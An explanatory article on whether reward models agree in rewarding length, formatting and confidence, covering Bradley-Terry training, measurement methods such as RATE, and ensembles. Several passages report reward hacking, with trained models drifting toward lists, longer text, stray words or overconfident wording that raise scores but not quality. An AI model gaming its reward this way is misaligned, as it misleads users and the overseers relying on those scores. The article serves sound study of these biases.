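# Do reward models agree on whether to reward confidence, length and formatting?

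## What reward models do and why the direction of a preference matters

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to stand in for human preference. Simple rules can grade some tasks, for example by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against its tests. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that such rules often cannot capture more complex human preferences. Developers use reward models to train and steer language models on tasks that no simple rule can grade.

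Training makes a language model produce more of whatever raises the score. If a reward model gives extra credit for bullet points, the language model will tend to write more bullet points, whether or not they help the reader. Many organisations build reward models, using different data and different starting models, so these reward models may not all reward the same style.

### Training on chosen and rejected responses

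Reward models are trained on preference data. Each item holds a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels can come from human annotators, automatic checks against a known answer or other language models, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models.

Most reward models are language models that output a single number instead of predicting the next word. They compute this number from their internal state at the end of the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives their sizes as 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

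To learn from pairs, the model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

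Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the chosen response. A gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of zero gives 50%. If the rejected response scores 1 point higher, the probability falls to 27%.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{gap}})$, averaged over all the pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 1.31 for a gap of −1 and 0.05 for a gap of 3, so correcting a pair in the wrong order reduces the loss much more than widening a gap that is already large. The loss contains no term for truth, quality or style. If the chosen responses tend to be longer than the rejected ones, scoring longer responses higher lowers the loss, and the model can learn to do that.

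### How scores shape a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the responses that score well. A penalty with weight $\beta$ discourages it from moving too far from its starting version. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the ideal result of this training:

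$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of a response before training and $\pi^*$ the probability afterwards. Suppose two versions of an answer, one direct and one hedged, start out equally likely. If the reward model scores the hedged version lower by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the direct version becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the hedged one. If the reward model instead scores the hedged version higher by 1, and nothing else changes, the hedged version becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the direct one.

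Best-of-N selection needs no further training. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that this method came close to the greatest reward possible for a given KL divergence, while three common training algorithms fell well short. Developers also use reward models to filter training data.

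### Surface features, preferences and biases

A surface feature is a property of how a response is written that can change while the content stays the same. Examples are length, bold text and hedging, which is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure". The sign of a preference is positive if adding the feature raises the reward and negative if it lowers the reward, with the rest of the response held as fixed as possible.

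OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a small feature favored by a reward signal reached ChatGPT's users. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs for the same problem. The outputs were not edited copies of each other, so other differences may have affected the scores. The habit also spread to samples without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions increased during training by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it.

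Nobody at OpenAI wanted the goblins, so it is easy to call that preference a fault. It takes more argument to say the same of a preference about hedging or length. A reward model's preference is a pattern in its scores, and it is a bias only if it departs from some standard that comes from outside the model.

Correctness is one such standard. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, apply it to hedging. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and +U the same answer with an expression of uncertainty. For a reward model that is capable at the task, they require

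$$r(C) \geq r(C{+}U) \geq r(I{+}U) \geq r(I).$$

Under this rule, a model may score hedging lower when the answer is right, but doing so when the answer is wrong is a bias. A model that always penalises hedging therefore breaks the rule only on wrong answers, even though its preference has the same direction in both cases. For length, Fein and colleagues ask whether the model picks a correct answer over an incorrect one equally often when the correct answer is concise and when it is verbose.

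Human judgement is the other obvious standard, but it is less clear-cut because people have habits as well as considered views. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a habitual liking for familiar formats or concise answers, even where that habit reverses the ranking people would reach on reflection. A reward model could then match its annotators' choices and still be biased by the standard of their considered judgement. More preference data of the same kind would not resolve this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, so a feature that is irrelevant to quality can look just like one that matters.

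### A panel of five reward models

Comparing the direction of a preference across reward models requires running the same tests on each model. Fein and colleagues did this with five public reward models, and much of the evidence on agreement comes from those five.

| Model | Developer | Base model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork AI | Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% |
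| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork AI | Qwen3-8B | 85.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork AI | Qwen3-0.6B | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Allen Institute for AI | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | OpenAssistant | DeBERTa-v3-large | 26.4% |

Fein and colleagues measured the accuracies. On most RewardBench 2 questions, a model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score about 25%.

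The three Skywork models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated preference pairs using only the Bradley–Terry objective. These three share a training pipeline but have different base models, so a difference between them suggests an effect of the base model. Malik and colleagues trained the AllenAI model. The DeBERTa model, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), is much older. Its four listed training datasets include comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. It differs from the other four models in architecture, data and age, so comparing it with them cannot isolate the cause of a difference.

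The five models also give fewer than five independent results, since three come from one pipeline. The wider field has the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench either used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data.

### Why signs are comparable and sizes are not

Fein and colleagues write that the "magnitude and the sign of each bias vary across RMs". Differences in magnitude and differences in sign need different treatment because reward models have no common unit.

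Suppose someone multiplies all of a model's scores by a positive constant $c$ and adds an offset $b(x)$ that can differ from prompt to prompt. Let $y_1$ be a response with the feature and $y_0$ the same response without it. The new difference in reward is

$$[c\,r(x, y_1) + b(x)] - [c\,r(x, y_0) + b(x)] = c\,[r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)].$$

The offset cancels, and a positive $c$ multiplies the size of the difference without changing its sign.

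Offsets are arbitrary because, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show in *Helping or Herding?*, adding any prompt-dependent constant leaves the Bradley–Terry objective unchanged. Two models can therefore fit the data equally well with different offsets. Scale is less free in theory, because stretching the gaps between rewards changes the predicted probabilities, but in practice it varies widely. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found that chosen responses outscored rejected ones by an average of 0.005 for DeBERTa, 2.81 for the AllenAI model and 10.68 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. The gaps for the other two Skywork models were 3.65 and 20.22, so even models from one pipeline differed more than fivefold. Taken literally as a Bradley–Terry prediction, a gap of 20 means odds of nearly half a billion to one in favor of the chosen response.

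A hedging penalty of 0.5 points would therefore be huge for DeBERTa and slight for a model with a typical margin of 20. Dividing each penalty by the model's own margin doesn't solve this problem here, because DeBERTa's margin is uncertain by about 0.005 either way and could be zero. Its margin is tiny partly because its scores use a small unit and partly because it performs barely above chance on this benchmark.

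For a single pair of responses, the sign of the score difference stays the same under any transformation that keeps the scores in order. The sign of an average over many pairs stays the same under the constant rescaling above, but a transformation that compresses large scores more than small ones can reverse it, because it changes how much each pair counts. The sign also doesn't show how strong a preference is, and that strength affects training. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the KL weight $\beta$ by $c$. In the earlier example, doubling the scores would raise the ratio between the direct and hedged answers from 7.4 to about 55.

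### What disagreement changes in practice

If one reward model rewards a trait and another penalizes it, the choice between them determines whether training pushes the language model toward that trait or away from it. Accuracy figures may not reveal such disagreements. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models per task. On the two tasks with human preference data, the standard deviation of the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs was below one percentage point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. RLHF increased the disagreement because the language model became closely fitted to the particular reward model used to train it. These figures include every kind of disagreement, so they do not show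 how much came from style.

Corrections are also hard to transfer between models. In 2025 Huang and colleagues published a method that estimates how a model's reward varies with length and removes the trend. Fein and colleagues applied it to their panel, used each corrected model to pick the best of 64 responses to open-ended prompts, and compared the picks with those of the uncorrected model using a win rate that adjusts for length. For DeBERTa, the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.17 to 0.05, and the win rate was 50.4%, slightly better than no correction. The AllenAI model already gave slightly higher rewards to shorter responses, with a correlation of −0.06. The correction moved this to −0.10, and the win rate was 48.7%, worse than no correction. This is partly because the method fits one trend across all prompts, while the model picks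 among responses to a single prompt.

Averaging several reward models, instead of choosing one, can reduce biases that they don't share, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. The scores need a common scale first, or the model with the largest numbers will dominate. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract an offset from each model's scores and divide by a scale factor. Preferences of +1 and −1 for length in two models then average to zero, and a bias found in only one of five models shrinks to a fifth of its size. But if all five models deduct a point for hedging, the average also drops by a point.

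Afrin and Shihab put this in terms of variance. They split each model's error into a part common to all the models, $c$, and a part of its own, $u_j$. If these parts are independent and the individual parts have equal variance, the error of an average over $J$ models has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}.$$

If the shared and individual parts of the error each have a variance of 1, a single model has an error variance of 2, averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, and no number of models can reduce it below 1. Disagreement between the models reflects only the individual parts, so the models can agree closely and still all be wrong. Consistent with this, Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that averaging in training recovers the ideal outcome if the models' errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking, in which a language model gains reward by exploiting the scorer's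 errors, persists when the models share the same errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models shared errors in real training runs. When they trained an assistant against an average of five reward models, about half of its answers were lists. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among chosen and rejected responses. When they trained a summarization model against another such average, its summaries doubled in length. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with a group of language models as evaluators. Late in training, their combined reward kept rising while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell.

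In Fein and colleagues' panel, some reward models prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones, but most penalise hedging. Averaging their scores on a common scale could therefore offset some of the length preferences but would leave most of the hedging penalty.

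## How the direction of a preference is measured

Ideally, a researcher would find the sign of a preference by adding a feature to a response, changing nothing else, and checking whether the reward rises or falls. Adding a feature to text usually changes something else too, so researchers use correlation, regression or pairs of edited responses. These methods can give opposite signs for the same reward model.

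### Correlation and confounding

Correlation needs only a set of scored responses. Write $w^i = 1$ if response $i$ has the feature and $w^i = 0$ if it does not, with $n_1$ and $n_0$ responses in the two groups. The simplest estimate is the gap between the average rewards of the groups:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w^i=1} r(x^i, y^i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w^i=0} r(x^i, y^i).$$

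Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call this the naive estimator in *RATE*. For a yes-or-no feature, the estimate always has the same sign as the correlation between the feature and the reward.

The trouble is that responses with the feature usually differ from the others in further ways. Suppose a reward model gives 4 points for a correct answer and deducts 1 point for a long one. Someone tests it on 100 answers, and the long answers also happen to be the better ones:

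| | Correct | Incorrect | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 answers, reward 3 | 10 answers, reward −1 | 2.2 |
| Short | 10 answers, reward 4 | 40 answers, reward 0 | 0.8 |

Long answers score 1.4 points higher on average, so the naive estimate is positive, even though the model subtracts a point from every long answer. Correctness is a confounder because it tends to come with length and raises the reward by itself. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help, because the estimate would settle at +1.4. Reber and colleagues point out that if the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, the naive estimator can even show a large effect of sentiment on a reward model whose scores don't depend on sentiment.

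### Regression on several features

Regression tries to separate the features by fitting them all at once. Lamparth and colleagues collect the features in a vector $\Phi$ and define the linear reliance of a reward model on them as

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r],$$

where the averages run over the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses used for testing. The term $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$ captures how strongly each feature goes with the reward. The matrix $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ captures how the features go with one another, and multiplying by its inverse removes that overlap. Each entry of $g$ is the weight of one feature in the weighted sum of features that best fits the reward.

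In the example, let the features be correctness and length, each 0 or 1. Half of the answers are correct, half are long and 40% are both, so

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 \\ 1.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The regression recovers the 4 points for correctness and the deduction for length only because correctness is one of its features. With only length and a constant as features, the weight on length goes back to +1.4. Nobody has a complete list of what makes an answer to an open-ended question good, so Lamparth and colleagues treat $g$ as a measure of association, not of cause.

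Some features are also hard to separate from length. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of exclamation marks, whose number can't vary freely at a fixed length because a very short response has no room for many of them. The same is true of bullet points and headers. $g$ also depends on the test responses as well as the model. If a reward rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, length gets a positive weight on a test set of short answers and a negative weight on a test set of long ones.

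A further sign reversal comes from mixing prompts. Suppose two answers to an easy question have 50 and 100 words and score 1.0 and 0.5, while two answers to a hard question have 400 and 450 words and score 5.0 and 4.5. Across all four answers, length and reward rise together. For each question, though, the longer answer scores half a point less. The comparison within a question is the one that affects training, because the offsets between prompts are arbitrary. Lamparth and colleagues therefore give a centred version of their measure. It subtracts from every reward and every feature its average for that prompt, and then runs the regression on what remains:

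$$g_{\text{cent}} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\bar\Phi\bar\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\bar\Phi\,\bar r].$$

A length correction can appear to work when correlations are measured across prompts but not when they are measured within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues tested the correction of Huang and colleagues on answers to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Across prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, all four of the state-of-the-art reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were larger in size than before.

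### Counterfactual pairs and two ways to summarise them

A counterfactual pair avoids confounding if its two responses differ only in the feature being measured. In the example above, lengthening a short answer without changing its correctness lowers the reward by 1 point, regardless of how the original 100 answers were distributed.

Pairs also make it possible to test features that rarely occur naturally. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) considered comparing ordinary responses with and without a feature, prompt by prompt, but decided against it because responses with the feature may be too rare to sample. One feature they tested, triple spaces between words, appeared in none of their sampled responses.

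Their measure is the mean reward difference,

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[r(x, y^i_{A=1}) - r(x, y^i_{A=0})\big],$$

where $y^i_{A=1}$ and $y^i_{A=0}$ are the versions of response $i$ with and without feature $A$. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, instead count how often the version with the feature wins. If $\Delta_i$ is the reward difference in pair $i$, the skew rate over $N$ pairs is

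$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The skew rate and the mean difference can indicate opposite preferences for the same pairs. For example, if a feature raises the reward by 0.1 in nine pairs and lowers it by 2.0 in a tenth, the skew rate is 90%, which indicates a strong preference for the feature. The mean difference is (0.9 − 2.0)/10 = −0.11, which indicates a preference against it.

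Both numbers are correct, but which one predicts the outcome depends on how a developer uses the scores. If a system samples both versions for each of the ten prompts and keeps the higher-scoring one, it picks the version with the feature nine times. In reinforcement learning, the outcome depends on the KL weight $\beta$. Suppose both versions start out equally likely on every prompt, and training reaches the ideal result given earlier. With $\beta = 2$, the feature ends up in 49% of answers, slightly below the initial 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it ends up in 66%. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point, where the shift in the feature's share is roughly proportional to the mean difference. As $\beta$ shrinks, the share approaches the skew rate.

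Sampling error can also obscure the direction of a preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 prompts for each feature. With 100 pairs, a true skew rate of 50% will often be measured as anywhere between 40% and 60%, so a measured 55% is weak evidence that the true rate is above 50%.

The starting response can also change the answer. Reber and colleagues separate the effect among responses that already have the feature (the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT) from the effect among responses that lack it (the average treatment effect on the untreated, or ATU). If a share $p$ of the responses has the feature, the overall average treatment effect is

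$$\text{ATE} = p \cdot \text{ATT} + (1-p)\cdot \text{ATU}.$$

Suppose lists appear mostly in assembly instructions, where having one raises the reward by 1 point, and adding a list to any other answer lowers it by half a point. If 20% of the test responses contain lists, the overall effect is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If half of them do, the overall effect for the same reward model is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25.

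He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *RewardExplainer*. They had GPT-4o propose behaviours that might explain why a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored one response above another. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response raised its reward in 49.8% of cases, and removing it from the higher-scored response lowered the reward in 44.3%. Both happened in 35.0% of cases, so about three in ten of the behaviours that passed the first test failed the second. Some of these proposals were probably wrong, but they would have counted as confirmed if only the first test had been run.

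### Why a rewrite changes more than one thing

Researchers usually make their pairs by asking a language model to rewrite a response with one attribute changed. Ideally, the rewrite would be the text that the same writer would have produced in the same circumstances with only that attribute changed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls producing such text intractable and treats language model rewrites as approximations.

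Changing one feature of a text can change another. Adding a hedge makes the text longer, and turning a paragraph into a list removes its connecting phrases. The rewriting model also tends to make unrequested changes. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, although they had told it to change nothing else. When the text was a question, it often answered the question instead of rewriting it. When told to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, it produced one about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

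Such side effects can reverse the sign of the measured preference. The reward model in the earlier example gives 4 points for correctness and deducts 1 for length. If a language model lengthens ten short, incorrect answers and also corrects three of them, those three rise from 0 to 3 and the other seven fall from 0 to −1. The mean difference is +0.2, even though the reward model deducts a point for length every time.

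Careful instructions reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues used several rewriting models and told them to keep the length, style, tone and existing mistakes. In their checks, more than 90% of the rewrites contained the intended feature for 16 of the 17 features, and 77% did for the other, long bullet points. A language model also graded how cleanly the edits isolated the feature, and it gave the vast majority of pairs 9 or 10 out of 10.

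Even when a pair gets a high grade, a change that the grader would dismiss may still affect the reward. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, listed as Skywork-Llama-8B in the panel of five, often gives higher rewards to text with redundant spaces between words. To save money, they also used the original response as the version without the feature, since most of their features were rare. Those pairs therefore compare a rewritten text with an original, and any general effect of rewriting counts as an effect of the feature.

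### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, to remove that general effect. It compares two rewritten texts and never uses the score of the original. For a response without the feature, it works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the response to add the feature and is told to change nothing else.
2. The same model rewrites the result to take the feature out again.
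3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the second score is subtracted from the first.

For a response that starts with the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second puts it back. Writing $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the feature to $w$, the estimate for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(\text{Re}(y,1)) - r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks the feature,}\\[2pt] r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has it.}\end{cases}$$

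Averaging $\delta$ over each group gives the ATU and the ATT, and weighting these by the size of the groups gives the ATE.

In one example from Reber and colleagues, the original answer is a short explanation of how aluminium foil keeps things cool in the sun, with "form" typed for "from". ArmoRM, a public reward model, gave it 0.0786. GPT-4o's longer version, which also fixed the typo, scored 0.0954. A second rewrite, which shortened the text again, scored 0.1041. Comparing the longer version with the original suggests that length raises the score by 0.0168, while comparing it with the second rewrite suggests that length lowers the score by 0.0087. The choice of comparison therefore changes the sign of length's estimated effect here, though one answer can't establish what ArmoRM prefers in general.

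The method rests on two assumptions. Divide the properties of a response into the target feature $W$, properties $Z$ that rewriting never touches, such as topic, and properties $\xi$ that it may change, such as spelling. Reber and colleagues assume, first, that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite: GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. Second, they assume that the reward is a sum,

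$$r = r_{W,Z}(W, Z) + r_\xi(\xi),$$

so that a typo costs the same whether or not the feature is present. In a comparison of two rewrites, the expected value of $r_\xi$ is then the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = r_{W,Z}(1, Z) - r_{W,Z}(0, Z).$$

A single rewrite leaves the difference between the polished and original values of $r_\xi$ in the estimate. If polishing adds $q$ points, the feature's estimated effect is $q$ points too high when the rewrite adds the feature and $q$ points too low when it removes it. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the groups of responses with and without the feature are equally large and equally in need of polish. Reber and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with bounded rewards and independently sampled responses, RATE is right on average and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$,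 where $n$ is the number of responses, so four times as many responses halve the error. They present the proof as evidence that the approach can work, not that the assumptions always hold.

For length, the first assumption is doubtful. A model may add a useful example when it lengthens an answer and cut that example when it shortens the answer again. The side effect then depends on the direction of the rewrite, and RATE counts the value of the example as a reward for length. For the three corrected answers, RATE gives the right result of −1 as long as the shortened versions keep the correction. If shortening brings the mistakes back, the estimate again has the wrong sign.

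### How RATE performed in tests

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they already knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have close to zero effect on the score from the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel.

One review started with a vowel, contained typos and scored −7.6. The first rewrite started with a consonant, corrected the typos and scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, so the initial vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the number of typos increased, while RATE's estimate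 stayed near zero.

A second test replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a classifier that estimates whether a text is positive. Length should hardly affect its output. Reber and colleagues resampled the reviews so that the share of long ones rose in steps from 50% to 100% among the positive reviews and fell to zero among the negative ones. The naive estimate of length's effect changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly moved. A third test measured ArmoRM's preference for helpfulness. The true effect was unknown, but it should not have changed as the helpful answers in the test set became more complex. The naive estimate grew, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, with RATE's changing slightly less.

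These tests support RATE mainly in cases that suit it. GPT-4o fixes typos whichever way it rewrites a text, as the first assumption requires. The test on length used a sentiment classifier, whose score would not change if the longer reviews contained more useful information, whereas a reward model's might. No test established the true effect of length on a general reward model.

That limits what we can conclude from the results on real reward models, where the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the familiar "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The gap between the methods is good evidence that confounding inflates the naive figures, though RATE's figures for length may still include some effect of added or lost content. Correlations and controlled edits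 also give different directions for the length preference in some of the reward models discussed below. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each cost about $60, so cost is not much of an obstacle to using RATE.

### From a preference to a bias

Even a perfect estimate of the sign shows only what a reward model prefers. To find out whether people share the preference, Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 counterfactual pairs per feature and took the majority vote. Let $h_i = 1$ if the majority prefers the version with the feature and 0 if not. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which model and majority disagree:

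$$\text{Miscal} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0) - h_i\big|.$$

The right skew rate by this standard is the human one, which need not be 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data, with pairs made by rewriting twice. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people did so in 33.7%, so the majorities leaned in opposite directions. For structure, such as lists, the models' skew rate was far higher, at 89.5%, but people chose the structured version about as often, and the miscalibration rate was only around 15%. Structure was thus the stronger preference and length the clearer bias. (The appendix prints an instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, so the exact edit behind the structure figure is uncertain.)

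A reward model can have the same skew rate as people and still favour the feature in different pairs. If a model prefers the longer answer in the first 50 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in the other 50, both skew rates are 50%, but the miscalibration rate is 100% because they disagree on every pair. For sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the reward models and human judges had similar skew rates but disagreed on 40.6% of pairs.

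The human votes are an unreliable standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, then averaging. For length, the average was 71.9% after they dropped ties and three-way splits, so only about 16% of the votes were unanimous. Often, two of the three people preferred the shorter answer and the third did not. Some of the measured miscalibration on length must therefore be noise in the human labels. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but the three judges were among the paper's authors.

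Wang and colleagues replace the human vote with an LLM judge, a general language model that chooses between the two versions. They call a feature a bias if it raises the mean reward but the judge picks the version with it in fewer than half of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. On one batch of prompts asking for political opinions, triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41 and won 3% of the judge's comparisons, so they count as a bias. Spelling errors won 6% but don't count as a bias because they lowered the reward by 0.40.

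This definition covers only features that a reward model rewards too much. If a reward model penalises hedging but the judge prefers it, the mean difference is negative and the judge win rate is above one half, so the definition does not cover this case. To detect it, a researcher has to test the opposite feature, confident wording.

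## Confidence and hedging: what reward models reward

Researchers who test reward models for a preference for confidence have measured at least four different features:

| Feature | Example | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrase | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris." | "The answer is Paris." |
| Emphatic phrase | "I'm 100% certain it's Paris." | "It's Paris." |
| Stated confidence score | "It's Paris. Confidence: 9" | "It's Paris. Confidence: 2" |
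| Assertive tone | "You should expect around 70% accuracy." | "You can expect around 70% accuracy." |

A reward model can penalize hedging without rewarding explicit certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". A claim that reward models favour confidence therefore means little unless it specifies the two wordings compared.

### Plain, emphatic and hedged openers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, the oldest in the panel of five, to compare hedging and emphasis with plain wording. The model scored openers such as "I think it's" as responses to 183 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" The openers were drawn from 30 templates that language models often produce. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw hard questions about capitals with only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, and chose whether to rely on the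 agent or look the answer up later.

| Wording | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 9.5% |

Going from hedged to emphatic wording raises this model's average reward by 2.67 points, but going from plain to emphatic wording lowers it by 3.21. Whether the model appears to reward or penalise confidence therefore depends on whether emphatic wording is compared with hedged or plain wording.

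People relied on answers with plain openers about as often as on answers with emphatic ones. A language model trained on these scores would tend to drop both "I'm not sure" and "I'm certain", and its readers would trust its plain statements almost as much as emphatic ones. The reward model can therefore encourage overconfidence without rewarding emphatic language.

Oddly, the responses in the test contained no answers. "I think it's" stops before naming a capital, so the reward models scored unfinished sentences that could not be right or wrong.

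The sizes of the gaps are also hard to compare with later work. Fein and colleagues report average rewards of about 0.51 for the same model on RewardBench 2, so the two papers probably give its output on different scales. If one of them applied the sigmoid function σ, for instance, the scores of 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for emphatic and −1.86 for hedged would become 0.98, 0.69 and 0.14. The order would stay the same, but emphatic wording would be closer to plain than to hedged, whereas on the original scale it is closer to hedged.

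### Confidence scores on identical answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested stated confidence with complete responses. They took pairs of chosen and rejected responses from the original RewardBench and added an instruction to the prompt that asked for a confidence score. Then they appended "Confidence:" and a random whole number to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They ran four comparisons:

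1. The chosen response against the rejected one, with no scores added.
2. The chosen response with a high score against the same response with a low score.
3. The rejected response with a high score against the same response with a low score.
4. The chosen response with a low score against the rejected response with a high score.

The second and third comparisons use counterfactual pairs that differ only in a number. These pairs are cleaner than most because no language model rewrote the text.

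The results followed the same pattern for ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and for Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained by a different method described below. Both ranked most of the original pairs correctly. When two responses were identical except for the score, both models consistently ranked the one with the high score first, whether it was a chosen or a rejected response. In the fourth comparison, both ranked the rejected response first far more often than they had without the scores. In many pairs, the score affected the ranking more than whatever differences in correctness, tone or length had made the chosen response better.

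Leng and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, a reward model that developers use in reinforcement learning. It consistently preferred high confidence scores on rejected responses too. Preferring high confidence on a good answer is reasonable, so the evidence of bias comes from the rejected responses.

Tulu-2-DPO-7B is a special case because it has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on the preference pairs themselves. The reward is implicit, and it follows from the earlier formula for the ideal result of training. Solving that formula for the reward gives

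$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Now take one answer $a$ followed by either a high score $h$ or a low score $l$. The probability of the answer text appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$r(x, a, h) - r(x, a, l) = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(h \mid x, a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(h \mid x, a)} - \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x, a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(l \mid x, a)}\right].$$

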